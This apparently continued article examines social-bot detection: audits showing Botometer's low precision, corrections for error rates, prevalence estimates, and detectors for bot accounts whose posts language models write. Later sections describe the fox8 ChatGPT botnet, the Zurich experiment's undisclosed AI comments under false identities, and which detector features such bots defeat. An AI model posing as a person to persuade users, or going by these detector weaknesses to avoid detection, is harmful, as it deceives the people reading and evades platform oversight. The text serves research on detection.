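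For their second audit, Gallwitz and Kreil had the original list of flagged accounts from Dunn and colleagues, who had scored about 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines and counted 197,971 of them as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th flagged account, which gave them 132, but 11 no longer existed. They judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be human. The other five used some automation: a feed of Dutch job openings, an account that posted links about pit bulls, one that retweeted posts with the hashtag #GreenEnergy, one that shared travel news, and one belonging to a hospital doctor who used a service to tweet about medical topics.

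The humans included 17 people with academic or professional credentials who tweeted under their real names, among them a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two others had retweeted an appeal that contained the word "vaccinations" and sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two studies in which researchers checked Botometer's results by hand. L. He and colleagues labelled 500 random users from a debate about face masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of the users. Poddar and colleagues examined 68 flagged accounts from a study of opinions about vaccines. One was automated and shared articles from a personal blog, and the other 67 belonged to people.

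| Population | Flagged accounts checked | Automated | Precision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 | 0% | 0–2.7% |
| Accounts tweeting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 | 4.1% | 1.4–9.4% |
| Accounts tweeting about masks | 29 | 0 | 0% | 0–9.8% |
| Accounts tweeting about COVID-19 vaccines | 68 | 1 | 1.5% | 0.04–7.9% |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts. If a share $p$ of the flagged accounts are bots, the chance that a random sample of 109 contains no bots is $(1-p)^{109}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 2.7%, so finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with a precision of nearly 3%. At that precision, the German list would still contain about 7,300 bots.

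The intervals allow only for sampling error, not for auditors' mistakes or missing accounts. If all 11 of the missing vaccine accounts were bots, precision would be 16 out of 132, or 12%. Missing accounts may well include a higher share of bots than the rest. When Pew Research Center looked up the accounts in its study of tweeted links, those that Botometer had flagged were 4.6 times more likely to have been suspended than those it had not.

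In Pew's own audit of 100 random accounts, which its researchers labelled by hand, a threshold of 0.37 gave a precision of 82% and a recall of 86%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same 100 accounts, but that can't explain a gap between 82% and 4%.

Emilio Ferrara, one of Botometer's makers, mentions further checks in his 2022 survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*. In a study of COVID-19 tweets that he co-wrote, three researchers examined 200 accounts and agreed with Botometer 88% of the time. In an earlier study, he looked up the top 15 bots that a different detector had found in the MacronLeaks campaign, a disinformation effort before the 2017 French election. He counted the 13 that had been deleted, suspended or restricted as correct detections. But Twitter also suspends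 people, so a suspension doesn't prove that an account was a bot, and the 15 accounts were not a random sample.

Much of the difference between Pew's results and those of Gallwitz and Kreil probably comes from the accounts they studied. Pew studied accounts that tweeted links to popular websites, which bots often do, and the same detector has higher precision where bots are common. The two teams may also have applied different standards. Pew's coders asked whether an account *appeared* automated, while Gallwitz and Kreil searched for traces of automation and for the person behind the account. Both teams would have to label the same accounts to separate the two explanations.

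A detector can also have low precision without a high false positive rate. Gallwitz and Kreil estimate that the vaccine study counted about 190,000 humans as bots, which is nearly all the flagged accounts but only 3.7% of the accounts scored. By contrast, if the audit of the German followers is right, Botometer flagged about half or more of the humans among them.

### Why Botometer flagged these people

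More than 20% of the accounts in the German sample had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years. By May 2022 Botometer's website warned visitors that an inactive account's score might be inaccurate, but a researcher who downloaded scores in bulk could easily have missed the warning.

Cross-posting was another likely cause. @CDU_VS, a local branch of a German party, was quite active, but its operator often shared posts through the "Tweet" button on Facebook and Instagram. Six other people had tweeted from a game app such as 8 Ball Pool, which often rewards players for announcing their progress. Gallwitz and Kreil reproduced the effect of a single tweet, but the other explanations are guesses.

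Botometer's makers had found similar causes. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* mentions people whose tweets came from connected apps, unusually active people who retweeted a lot, organisations where several staff shared one account, and people who tweeted in more than one language.

These causes help explain why Botometer flagged 67% of the German followers but only 3.9% of the vaccine accounts at the same threshold of 0.5. Every vaccine account had posted at least one tweet about vaccines during the study, so the sample contained no long-inactive accounts and few with only one tweet. A researcher can avoid many false alarms by excluding long-inactive and single-tweet accounts before scoring, as long as the report says so.

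### The dispute with Botometer's makers

Yang and colleagues accuse Botometer's critics of cherry-picking. That charge applies more to tests on hand-picked lists of famous people than to these audits, where a fixed rule determined which accounts were included. Gallwitz and Kreil did choose the two studies, but they had few options because, they write, only Dunn and colleagues gave them a list.

Their other charge, that the critics attack a straw man, is more convincing. Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that social bot research as a field is "fundamentally flawed". Cresci and colleagues fairly object that the pair tested one detector, of a type already known to have problems with unfamiliar accounts, and ignored detectors that look for coordinated groups. Two audits of 230 accounts are strong evidence against counting Botometer's flags in those two populations, but they have little bearing on methods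 that work differently.

Gallwitz and Kreil's audit does not fully support their conclusion that the best guess for the 2017 German campaign is zero bots, instead of about 83,000. They audited their own list of flagged accounts, not Keller and Klinger's. Botometer had flagged five times as large a share of followers in 2019 as in 2017, so Keller and Klinger's older, shorter list may have contained a higher proportion of bots.

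Cresci and colleagues also object to the labelling, for which Gallwitz and Kreil published no criteria. Gallwitz and Kreil counted news agencies' automatic headlines as human, treated cross-posting as human activity, and sometimes ignored suspended accounts and sometimes counted them as human. In the German sample, they describe eight accounts that cross-posted or tweeted from a game. Stricter labelling that counted all eight as partly automated would raise precision from zero to 7%.

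Varol, who helped build Botometer, raises a harder problem in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022), although he doesn't discuss these audits. He points out that companies sell old accounts for use in new campaigns and some operators delete posts to hide signs of automation. People then treat a dormant account as human because nothing shows that it is a bot.

An account with one old tweet gives an auditor almost nothing to judge. If Gallwitz and Kreil had recorded all such accounts in the German sample as undecided, they could have concluded only that precision was between zero and a little over 20%. Some of these accounts clearly belonged to people, such as the woman who asked Microsoft for help. But Botometer had no better evidence than the auditors did, and "undecided" would have been the right verdict for many of the accounts, because the absence of any sign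 of human activity doesn't show that an account is a bot.

Auditors can also miss a bot that imitates a person well, as *Online Human-Bot Interactions* notes about its own annotators. This can't explain the 17 professionals whom Gallwitz and Kreil identified, but it could apply to some of the anonymous accounts. A classifier might detect patterns in thousands of timestamps that a person overlooks. But Botometer learned largely from labels assigned by people, so there is no particular reason to trust it on bots that people can't recognise.

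The bots that a detector missed could also far outnumber those it found. The vaccine audit suggests that about 8,200 of the flagged accounts used automation. If just 1% of the 4.9 million unflagged accounts were bots, there would be 49,000 more, and Botometer would have found only one bot in seven. Gallwitz and Kreil wrote in 2022 that they had yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot, but they had looked only where Botometer had pointed. (The University of Zurich's bots on Reddit, which posed as people to change users' minds, came close three years later, although researchers ran them.)

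Both sides agree that researchers should check some of a detector's results by hand and share their data. Gallwitz and Kreil also advise readers to ignore any claim about the number of bots if it comes without a list of the accounts.

### Is counting flagged accounts circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil base their charge of circularity on the rule that an ideal classifier would follow. Let $b$ be the true share of bots and $x$ everything that the classifier knows about an account. The classifier makes the fewest errors if it flags the account whenever

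$$b \cdot p(x \mid \text{bot}) > (1-b) \cdot p(x \mid \text{human}),$$

where $p(x \mid \text{bot})$ is how common such accounts are among bots and $p(x \mid \text{human})$ is how common they are among humans. Researchers therefore need to know $b$ to choose the best threshold, but $b$ is what they are trying to measure. If they expect many bots, they will set a low threshold and find many. If they keep the usual threshold, they implicitly assume that bots are as common in their sample as in the detector's training or test data.

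In a population with no bots, the toy detector from the discussion of thresholds flags 25% of accounts at a threshold of 0.5, 9% at 0.7 and 1% at 0.9. A researcher could report any of these figures as the share of bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil see a similar problem in hand labelling. Someone who has read that Twitter is full of bots will expect to find many and will interpret unusual behaviour as a sign of automation. Gallwitz and Kreil's own audits could be biased in the opposite direction, because they were sceptical from the start.

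The argument is right about raw counts, except where a detector separates bots from humans almost perfectly. But someone who has measured an imperfect detector's recall and false positive rate at a given threshold can still estimate $b$ from the share of accounts it flags, even if the threshold was a poor choice.

### Correcting the count

Let $q$ be the share of accounts that the detector flags, $r$ its recall, and $s$ its specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The flagged accounts consist of the bots it catches and the humans it wrongly flags:

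$$q = r\,b + (1-s)(1-b).$$

Solving for the true share of bots gives

$$b = \frac{q + s - 1}{r + s - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the first section's example, the detector flagged 22.4% of accounts, with a recall of 89% and a specificity of 85%. The formula gives $(0.224 + 0.85 - 1)/(0.89 + 0.85 - 1) = 0.10$, the true share of bots.

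Suppose instead that a detector flags 10% of accounts. The corrected share depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True share if recall is 60% | True share if recall is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| 97% | 12.3% | 8.0% |
| 95% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| 92% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

With a recall of 60%, the estimated share of bots is 9.1% if specificity is 95% and zero if it is 90%. At 90% specificity, wrongly flagged humans would account for all the flags. Below 90%, the formula gives a negative number of bots, usually because the specificity was measured on a different kind of account.

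Few studies measure specificity precisely enough to correct the count well. In the mask study, Botometer flagged 29 of 500 people, so its specificity was about 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 92% to 96%. If a detector with that specificity and a recall of 60% flagged 10% of accounts, the true share of bots could be between 4% and 11%, even after a team had labelled 500 accounts by hand.

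Using error rates from another study is even riskier, because the rates can vary widely. Botometer wrongly flagged about 4% of humans in the vaccine study and at least half of humans in the German one, even though the German study used a stricter threshold.

Researchers can avoid borrowed rates by auditing both the flagged and the unflagged accounts in their own study. If $P$ is the precision and $m$ is the share of bots among the unflagged accounts, then

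$$b = q\,P + (1-q)\,m.$$

$m$ is usually small, but it applies to so many accounts that a small error in it can change the count substantially. Even if auditors find no bots among 300 unflagged accounts, $m$ could still be 1%, which would mean 49,000 missed bots in the vaccine study.

Either formula counts only the bots that auditors can recognise. Cresci and colleagues argue that nobody can collect a representative sample of bots, because some bot networks remain undiscovered. Nobody can therefore measure a detector's recall for all bots, and a corrected count at best estimates how many accounts careful auditors would call bots.

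### How many accounts are bots?

The best-known estimates count different things:

| Estimate | Data from | Share of what | What counts as a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15% | 2015–2016 | Active English-language accounts on Twitter | An account above a Botometer threshold |
| 66% | 2017 | Tweeted links to popular websites | A link from an account above a Botometer threshold |
| 21.1% | 2018 | Accounts that tweeted about the US midterms | An account above a Botometer threshold |
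| Fewer than 5% | 2022 | Twitter's "monetizable" daily users | An account that Twitter judged to be false or spam |

The 9–15% estimate comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, which collected about a tenth of all public tweets for three months from October 2015. It kept English-language accounts that had tweeted at least 200 times in total and at least 90 times in those months, which left about 14 million. This excluded people who mostly read Twitter and fake followers that never tweet.

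The range from 9% to 15% comes from differences in training data and is not a margin of error. A model trained only on spammers caught in traps gave 9%, and models trained only on newer, hand-labelled accounts gave up to 15%. Models trained on mixtures of the two gave estimates in between. Each estimate counts the accounts flagged at the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled accounts, without correcting for errors.

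Their published error rates can't correct the count either. With a recall of 89% and a specificity of 85%, a flagged share of 15% gives an estimated true share of zero, and a flagged share of 9% gives minus 8%. These rates came from a sample balanced by score, in which hard-to-classify accounts with middling scores were much more common than on Twitter.

A better guide is the trap-trained model's accuracy, which was 86% once the sample was weighted to match Twitter. If that accuracy holds for the count of 9%, the model misclassified 14% of accounts, and the true share of bots could be anywhere from 5% to 23%. It would be 5% if all the flagged accounts were human and the model missed bots amounting to 5% of accounts, and 23% if every flag was correct and the missed bots amounted to 14%. The paper suggests that even 15% may be conservative because annotators can miss sophisticated bots, but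 false alarms could just as easily make that figure too high.

Pew studied about 1.2 million tweets that linked to 2,315 popular websites, posted by 140,545 accounts in the summer of 2017. It found that suspected bots posted 66% of the links. This figure is often mistaken for a share of accounts, but an account that posted 100 links counted 100 times. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to news sites, while the 500 most active humans posted 6%.

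Pew's figures on suspended accounts imply that it flagged about 43% of the accounts. When precision and recall come from the same population, the true share is the flagged share multiplied by precision and divided by recall. With Pew's precision of 82% and recall of 86%, that gives about 41%, so the correction changes the estimate only slightly. Pew measured both at a slightly lower threshold than it used for the main result. Only 636 of the profiles, fewer than one in 200, contained "bot" or "automat", so a count of self-declared bots would have been almost a hundred times smaller than a count of detected bots. Not all of those 636 accounts were automated.

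Correcting the 66% requires error rates per link rather than per account, because misjudging one very active person can misclassify hundreds of links. With a recall of 86%, bots would have posted less than half the links only if Botometer had wrongly flagged the people behind more than 46% of human-posted links. It did flag at least half the humans among the German followers, but many of those people were inactive and would have posted few links or none. Pew's claim that automated accounts posted most of the links is therefore fairly robust, at least if its coders could recognise automation. Many of the bots may have been harmless news feeds. Excluding the 1,980 verified accounts that Botometer had flagged left the figure at 66%.

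Ferrara's survey combines estimates from several such studies and concludes that roughly 12.5% of all Twitter accounts, plus or minus two percentage points, engage in spam. But the studies covered different groups, including people who discussed elections and accounts involved in MacronLeaks, so their average doesn't describe Twitter as a whole. The survey also lists an accuracy of 99.4% for the midterm study by Luceri and colleagues. That number is the share of accounts without a Botometer score that Twitter had suspended, so it doesn't measure how accurate the scores were.

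Twitter maintained that fewer than 5% of its monetizable daily active users, the accounts that log in on a given day and can see advertisements, were false or spam accounts. Varol reports 237.8 million such users in mid-2022, so 5% would be about 12 million. Twitter's figure became a point of dispute in Elon Musk's takeover of the company. He agreed to buy it in April 2022, put the deal on hold in May over spam and fake accounts, tried to withdraw in July, and completed the purchase in October.

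Twitter counted spam and fake accounts rather than automated ones, so its count could include a person with a fake identity but would not have included a weather bot. It also excluded dormant accounts, even if someone could activate them later. Twitter warned investors that the real number could be higher.

The 5% is therefore compatible with the older estimate of 9–15%. Even at 15%, the 14 million accounts in that study would include 2.1 million bots, less than 1% of Twitter's daily users in 2022.

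Outsiders can't correct Twitter's figure because they don't know the error rates behind it. If Twitter flagged 5% of accounts as false or spam, caught 60% of them and flagged no genuine accounts, the true share would be 8.3%. If it also flagged 3% of genuine accounts, the true share would be 3.5%. Varol notes that the company could see IP addresses, clicks and login times that outside researchers could not, so it was better placed to judge individual accounts. It also had a financial interest in a low number, and Musk had an interest in a high one once he wanted to leave the deal.

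### What X's recent numbers show

X has recently announced numbers of accounts rather than shares of users. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported one purge in July. In August, X said it had found a Chinese network of 200,000 bots, according to Moon's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* (2026). About 200 of them had allegedly focused on posting against AI data centres in the United States.

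A platform may remove many accounts because it has many bots, because it has become better at finding them, or because it has begun to remove accounts it used to tolerate. Estimating how many accounts on X are bots from the number of removals also requires knowing how many bots remain and how many people were wrongly removed. For comparison, 200,000 accounts would have been less than 0.1% of Twitter's daily users in 2022.

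The number of bots is also a poor measure of their influence. X had blamed the Chinese accounts for stirring up opposition to data centres. Stan (2026) reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that a Clemson University researcher checked the accounts and found that most had received no engagement.

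## Detecting accounts whose posts are written by language models

Most of the bots described so far repeated fixed messages, retweeted other accounts or filled in a template. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a different post each time and reply to what another user has just said. This weakens any detector that relies on bots' wording. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2026) lists many of the affected features. Ferrara wrote the paper in 2023, although the preprint is dated October 2026, so it describes the problem when such bots were new.

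### Which features lose their value

| Feature | What gave older bots away | When a language model writes the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same message many times | Mostly lost, because every post can be new |
| Grammar and vocabulary | Awkward or narrow wording | Mostly lost, because the text is fluent |
| Sentiment | An unusual emotional tone | Much weaker, because a model can write in any tone |
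| Timing | Very frequent or very regular posts | Unaffected by the text |
| Account history | A new account that follows many others and has few followers | Unaffected by the text, but misleading if the account has changed hands |
| Network | A tight group of accounts that follow and repost one another | Unaffected by the text, but no help against a bot that works alone |

The last three features keep whatever value they had, along with their old weaknesses, such as mistaking new users for bots.

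### The fox8 botnet

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) described a group of Twitter bots that they found because the operator had carelessly let the bots post ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT declines some requests with a stock reply containing the words "as an AI language model", and a program that posts everything the model returns will post these replies too.

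Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 of them by hand and judged 76 to be people who were posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output. The rest were probably bots, and some kept linking to the same three dubious news sites. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites, and Yang and Menczer named this group "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts don't count as self-declared bots because the operator didn't intend the refusals to reveal the automation.

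The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrencies, and many posted selfies stolen from other websites. On average, 26% of an account's posts were original tweets, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old. They looked less natural as a group, since each followed about 13 of the others, and two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

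Yang and Menczer ran Botometer and two detectors of machine-written text on the botnet:

| Detector | Result on fox8 |
|---|---|
| Botometer, threshold of 2.5 out of 5 | Recall close to zero |
| OpenAI's text classifier, all of an account's tweets joined together | Most accounts scored near zero, meaning human-written |
| OpenAI's text classifier, one tweet at a time | High scores for the refusals, but scores across the whole range for other tweets |
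| GPTZero, a commercial text detector | Scores near zero, even for the refusals |

Botometer may have missed fox8 for reasons other than the language model. It had also missed 97% of the "Bursty Bots" in Echeverría and colleagues' test, years before ChatGPT existed, and fox8's old accounts and varied activity would have looked human whatever text they posted. A detector based on coordination might have done better. Yang and Menczer recommend this approach for fox8 but did not test it.

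Researchers tried to turn OpenAI's classifier into a bot detector by averaging its scores over each account's tweets. They compared the bots with 1,140 human accounts from older datasets, whose tweets were written years before ChatGPT. The average score was 57.7 out of 100 for the bots and 48.6 for the humans. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, that threshold caught about 97% of the bots but also flagged about a third of the humans.

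The method did not work on ordinary accounts. Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of tweets in May 2023, and it flagged 815 (41%). They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60.

### What readers noticed on Reddit

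University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to argue against. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the accounts left more than 1,700 comments under false identities. Another model inferred users' age, gender, politics and other traits from their posting history so that the comments could appeal to them personally.

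The researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators in March 2025, as a planned step in the study. Neither readers nor Reddit had exposed it before then. A month later, the moderators informed users in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), which listed the 13 of 34 accounts that were still active. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters had "shadowbanned" the other 21, hiding their posts from other users without telling the accounts' owners.

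The filters stopped 62% of the accounts, but they may have reacted to the accounts being new, or to something else about how the researchers used them, rather than to machine-written text. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts. He also said that Reddit had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Both statements can be true if Reddit blocked the accounts one by one without seeing what connected them.

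The researchers write in their draft that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This is evidence that fluent, personal comments can pass without a public challenge, even in a forum whose members enjoy finding faults in arguments. It is weaker evidence that nobody suspected anything. The moderators had to assure users that the forum's Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts under the announcement, which suggests that the rule normally discourages such accusations. Readers may also never have seen some comments from the shadowbanned accounts, and the researchers reviewed every comment before it appeared, so they could have removed any that sounded odd. The experiment did not measure how often readers can tell AI comments from human ones, because nobody showed them a mixture and asked which was which.

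### Machine-written text and automated accounts

The Zurich researchers called the word "bots" "inaccurate and potentially misleading" because, they said, a person had reviewed and posted each comment. If that is right, people ran the accounts and a language model wrote the text. The accounts were still deceptive and broke the forum's rules, which also ban undisclosed AI-generated content.

Before language models, few people had a program that could write their posts for them, so machine-written text was a fairly good sign of a bot. Now it is necessary to ask separately whether a machine wrote the text and whether software runs the account:

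| Account | Did a machine write the text? | Does software run the account? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who pastes a chatbot's answers into replies | Yes | No |
| The Zurich accounts, as the researchers describe them | Yes | No |
| A bot that reposts newspaper headlines | No | Yes |
| The fox8 accounts | At least some of it | Almost certainly |

Even a perfect text detector, if used to find bots, would wrongly flag the person who used a machine to write and clear the bot that posted journalists' headlines. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots, that 40 of these bots use a language model, and that 90 of the 900 people also post machine-written text. The detector flags 130 accounts, but only 40 of them are bots, so its precision is 31% and it misses 60% of the bots.

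People who share text from ChatGPT can be mistaken for bots, and accounts that only repost give a text detector nothing to analyze. Both kinds of account are common enough to matter. Yang and Menczer looked for possible bots by searching for ChatGPT's best-known phrase, but 76 of the 100 accounts they sampled belonged to people who had posted or retweeted its text. They also examined the recent tweets of 3,870 random accounts and found that nearly half had no English tweets other than retweets.

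A detector based on timing or account history is better suited to the second question. It would probably classify the person as human, if their habits were otherwise ordinary, and it might catch the headline bot by its regularly timed posts. But it can't show whether a machine wrote either account's text. Botometer Blue reports a bot score and a "slop score" separately, although a high slop score doesn't show that software runs the account.

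### Detectors tested in 2026

Detectors published in 2026 report much better results than Yang and Menczer's, but none of these tests used a random sample of current accounts:

| Test | Bots | Who or what wrote the bots' text? | Result | Tested on data from elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | 1,045 real Twitter bots from 2017–2018 | Older bots; a simple program then altered the text | AUC of 0.98 | Only on 100 accounts without labels |
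| TRACE-Bot on fox8-23 | 1,140 real Twitter bots | ChatGPT, at least in part | 98.5% accuracy | No |
| TRACE-Bot on BotSim-24 | 1,906 simulated bots | Language models | 97.5% accuracy | No |
| CSC's text swap | Real Twitter bots from TwiBot-22 | Humans, whose text replaced the bots' own | F1 of the text classifier fell from 0.92 to 0.68 | No |
| CSC on BotSim-24 | Simulated bots | Language models | F1 of 0.998 | No, it also trained on BotSim-24 |

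In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, Katyal tested how well a detector works without reading any posts. A random forest with 24 features, such as account age, follower counts and username, had an AUC of 0.977. A text-only model reached 0.830, but it had only the profile description and one tweet from each account, so the comparison favoured account history.

Katyal then simulated the effect of a language model without using one. A program made the bots' tweets more like human tweets in surface features, such as the number of links. On the accounts held back for testing, the text classifier's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79. When Katyal replaced the classifier's text measurements with values drawn from human accounts, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The account-history classifier necessarily stayed at 0.98 because none of its features depends on the tweets.

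The human accounts in these data were also unusual. Twitter had verified 46% of them, compared with 1% of the bots, and a typical one had nearly 10,000 followers, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell well-known people from everyone else. The human accounts were 6.6 years old on average and the bots 3.9, so most of the fox8 accounts would have looked human by age. But the fox8 accounts averaged 74 followers, which would have made them look more like bots, as it would many ordinary people. Katyal did not test the classifier on fox8, and wrote that no public dataset of confirmed, manually labeled language-model bots existed, although Yang and Menczer had released fox8 in 2023.

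In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did use that dataset, called fox8-23, which pairs the 1,140 bots with the 1,140 older human accounts. Their detector combines an account's profile, the order in which it posts, replies and retweets, and its tweets' scores from two detectors of machine-written text. They trained it on 60% of the accounts, used 20% to adjust it and tested it on the remaining 20%. The published rates imply that it missed three of 228 bots and flagged four of 228 humans. The next-best detector made nine errors, compared with TRACE-Bot's seven. At the same error rates, on a platform where 1% of accounts were such bots, only about 36% of the accounts TRACE-Bot flagged would be bots.

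The posts added little to TRACE-Bot's accuracy. With the profile alone, it was just as accurate on fox8-23, and its accuracy on BotSim-24 rose from 97.5% to 99%. With only the scores from the text detectors, it was about 82% accurate on fox8-23 and 80% on BotSim-24.

A profile could easily reveal which collection an account came from. The fox8 bots belonged to one operation, and their profiles often mentioned cryptocurrencies. TRACE-Bot also uses time zones and language settings, which Twitter had stopped supplying before anyone collected the fox8 accounts. If the older human profiles still contained these details, an empty field would have been enough to suggest a bot. Hays and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in earlier datasets.

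The fox8-23 data also can't show how TRACE-Bot would classify a person who posts AI-written text, because all the human tweets predate ChatGPT. Yang and Menczer found thousands of other accounts that had posted the give-away phrase, apparently most of them human, but the dataset's human examples don't include these accounts. A detector trained on this dataset can therefore treat machine-written text as proof of a bot without misclassifying any of the people in it.

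BotSim-24 comes from a simulation in which bots driven by language models interact over several rounds. It has 1,906 bots and 1,000 accounts labelled as genuine. Its creators built the bots, so the bot labels are reliable, but the bots' profiles and habits reflect the creators' choices. Wang and colleagues describe their work as limited to Twitter, but *CSC* describes BotSim-24 as based on Reddit.

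*CSC* tested detectors on bots whose writing looks human. Qian and colleagues replaced the text of selected bots from TwiBot-22 with text from similar humans, leaving the bots' connections and profiles unchanged. The text classifier caught all of these bots before the swap and 60% afterwards. The network-based classifier and the combined detector stayed stable. This result supports using several kinds of evidence, but no language model wrote the replacement text, and the test did not cover bots whose connections or profiles also look human.

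On BotSim-24, by contrast, the CSC text classifier reached an F1 of 0.99 by itself. It did not rely on names, identifiers or the bots' character descriptions, which Qian and colleagues had removed. It may instead have learned the topics and style of the simulation's text, which it was trained on. TRACE-Bot reached 80% accuracy on the same dataset using scores from text detectors, which look for general signs of machine writing.

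Qiao and colleagues' detector was 96% accurate on a 2023 dataset of language-model bots that it had not trained on, which is the most encouraging sign that a detector can work on other bots. But the dataset's date and description suggest that it was fox8-23. If so, all of these results on real language-model bots come from a single botnet, which used ChatGPT within months of ChatGPT's release and whose operator failed to filter out its refusals.

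## Working out why a label and a score disagree

A label and a bot score conflict when a self-declared bot gets a low score or an account that has declared nothing gets a high one. A few checks usually narrow down the cause. It makes sense to start with checks that only require reading the records and to consider concealment last, because it is the most serious accusation and several innocent causes look like it.

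Before starting, write down where the declaration appeared and when, the date of the score, the version of the detector and the threshold.

### A declared bot with a low score

| Possible cause, in the order to check | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Different definition | The label covers an account that the detector's makers would call human, such as a moderator who runs one script |
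| Date of the score | The account became automated after the detector scored it |
| Threshold | The score is just below the cut-off, and other common thresholds would flag the account |
| Too little activity | The account had only a few posts when scored, and busier accounts of the same kind score higher |
| Language | The posts aren't in English, and the language-independent score is clearly higher |
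| Hybrid use | Regular automatic posts alternate with irregular ones that people wrote |
| Type absent from training | Other declared bots that do the same job also score low |

Concealment is an unlikely explanation here, since the operator has labeled the account as a bot. If the account shows no sign of automation, the label may be a joke, or a person may have taken over an old bot account and left the label on.

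### An undeclared account with a high score

| Possible cause, in the order to check | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Different definition | The detector counts partial automation, but the platform requires no label for it |
| Date of the score | The account has changed owners or habits since |
| Threshold | The score is just above the cut-off |
| Too little activity | The account is new or dormant, or has posted once or twice |
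| Language | The language-independent score is below the threshold |
| Hybrid use | Some posts come from Facebook, a game or a scheduling service, and others from a phone |
| Type absent from training | Known people in the same job or community also score high |
| Concealment | The account shows clear signs of software and claims to be a person |

A disagreement can have more than one cause. The best test is to change one thing, such as the threshold, and see whether the verdict changes. Nobody can rerun version 4 of Botometer on a live account, so an investigator may need to compare the account with similar ones that already have scores.

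A claim that an account is concealing automation needs positive evidence. astral100 describes how a Bluesky user called surfdude29 looked for such evidence by downloading accounts' complete public records, which Bluesky's protocol makes available to anyone. One account posted about 142 times a day, nearly always in reply to somebody. In 58% of 3,265 posts, it had liked a post, followed the author and replied within the same second. This is strong evidence of automation, because nobody does that by hand. The account's frequent use of "tbh" and its six-hour break at the same time every day, which astral100 also lists, are weaker evidence, because many people write "tbh" and the break could be when somebody sleeps.

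Another account posed as a woman and gathered more than 5,000 followers. About 12% of its posts appeared at exactly zero seconds past the minute, seven times the 1.7% expected by chance. Other posts clustered six to ten seconds past the minute, which would fit a program that starts on the minute and waits for a language model to finish writing. The timing is evidence of software but not of deception, because a scheduling tool can also post on the minute. The evidence of deception is the woman's life story, which contradicted itself across at least ten posts.

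surfdude29 also asked the operators of these two accounts, and of a third, to add the bot label. The third did so within hours and the other two did not. Asking costs nothing, but only a yes is informative, because a person whom somebody has mistaken for a bot might ignore the request too.

### Three worked examples

All three accounts are invented.

**A flood-warning bot that rarely posts.** A river authority's account carries a bot label, has 30,000 followers and has posted 15 times in four years. Its archived Botometer X score, from April 2023, is 0.15. Software writes and sends every post, so the account is a bot by any definition that doesn't require deception. The score's date can't explain the disagreement, because the same program has run since 2019, and neither can the choice of threshold, because 0.15 is below all the usual ones. Language can't be the cause either, because the archived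 scores come from BotometerLite, which doesn't analyze posts.

The remaining explanations are that the account posts too little or that its type was absent from the training data. To distinguish them, one can look up a river-level feed that has a similar following but posts every hour. Suppose it scores 0.2. The low posting rate is then probably not the main cause. More likely, the detector missed this bot because it learned to classify accounts with many followers as human, and its training data included few public-service feeds that would have corrected this.

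A town councillor in Bavaria has no bot label on her account, but version 4 gave it a score of 0.82 in 2021. The account has the same owner as in 2021. Of its 60 tweets, 55 were cross-posted from Facebook and five came from her phone. She tweets in German, but 0.82 is the English score. The language-independent score from the same day is 0.58, which would classify the account as a bot at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.76.

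Language therefore explains part of the high score. Some of her colleagues tweet just as rarely, but from their phones, and their language-independent scores are around 0.3. This suggests that cross-posting explains more of the rest than inactivity does, though a handful of colleagues is too few to be sure. She uses her real name and writes every word herself, so she should count as human in a study of fake accounts. Researchers studying automation could count her as a hybrid, provided they decided this before they saw her score.

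**A company that schedules its posts.** A shop's account on X has no label and a score of 0.62, so it would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Its staff write the week's posts on Monday, and a scheduling service publishes them at 9:00 and 15:00. The staff answer customers by hand.

X's definition leaves it unclear whether the shop's account should have a label. X describes automated accounts as ones that "perform programmed actions through the X API", so the account fits the wording if the scheduling service uses that API. But X's examples are bots that find vaccine appointments and warn of disasters, and the company may not have had shops in mind.

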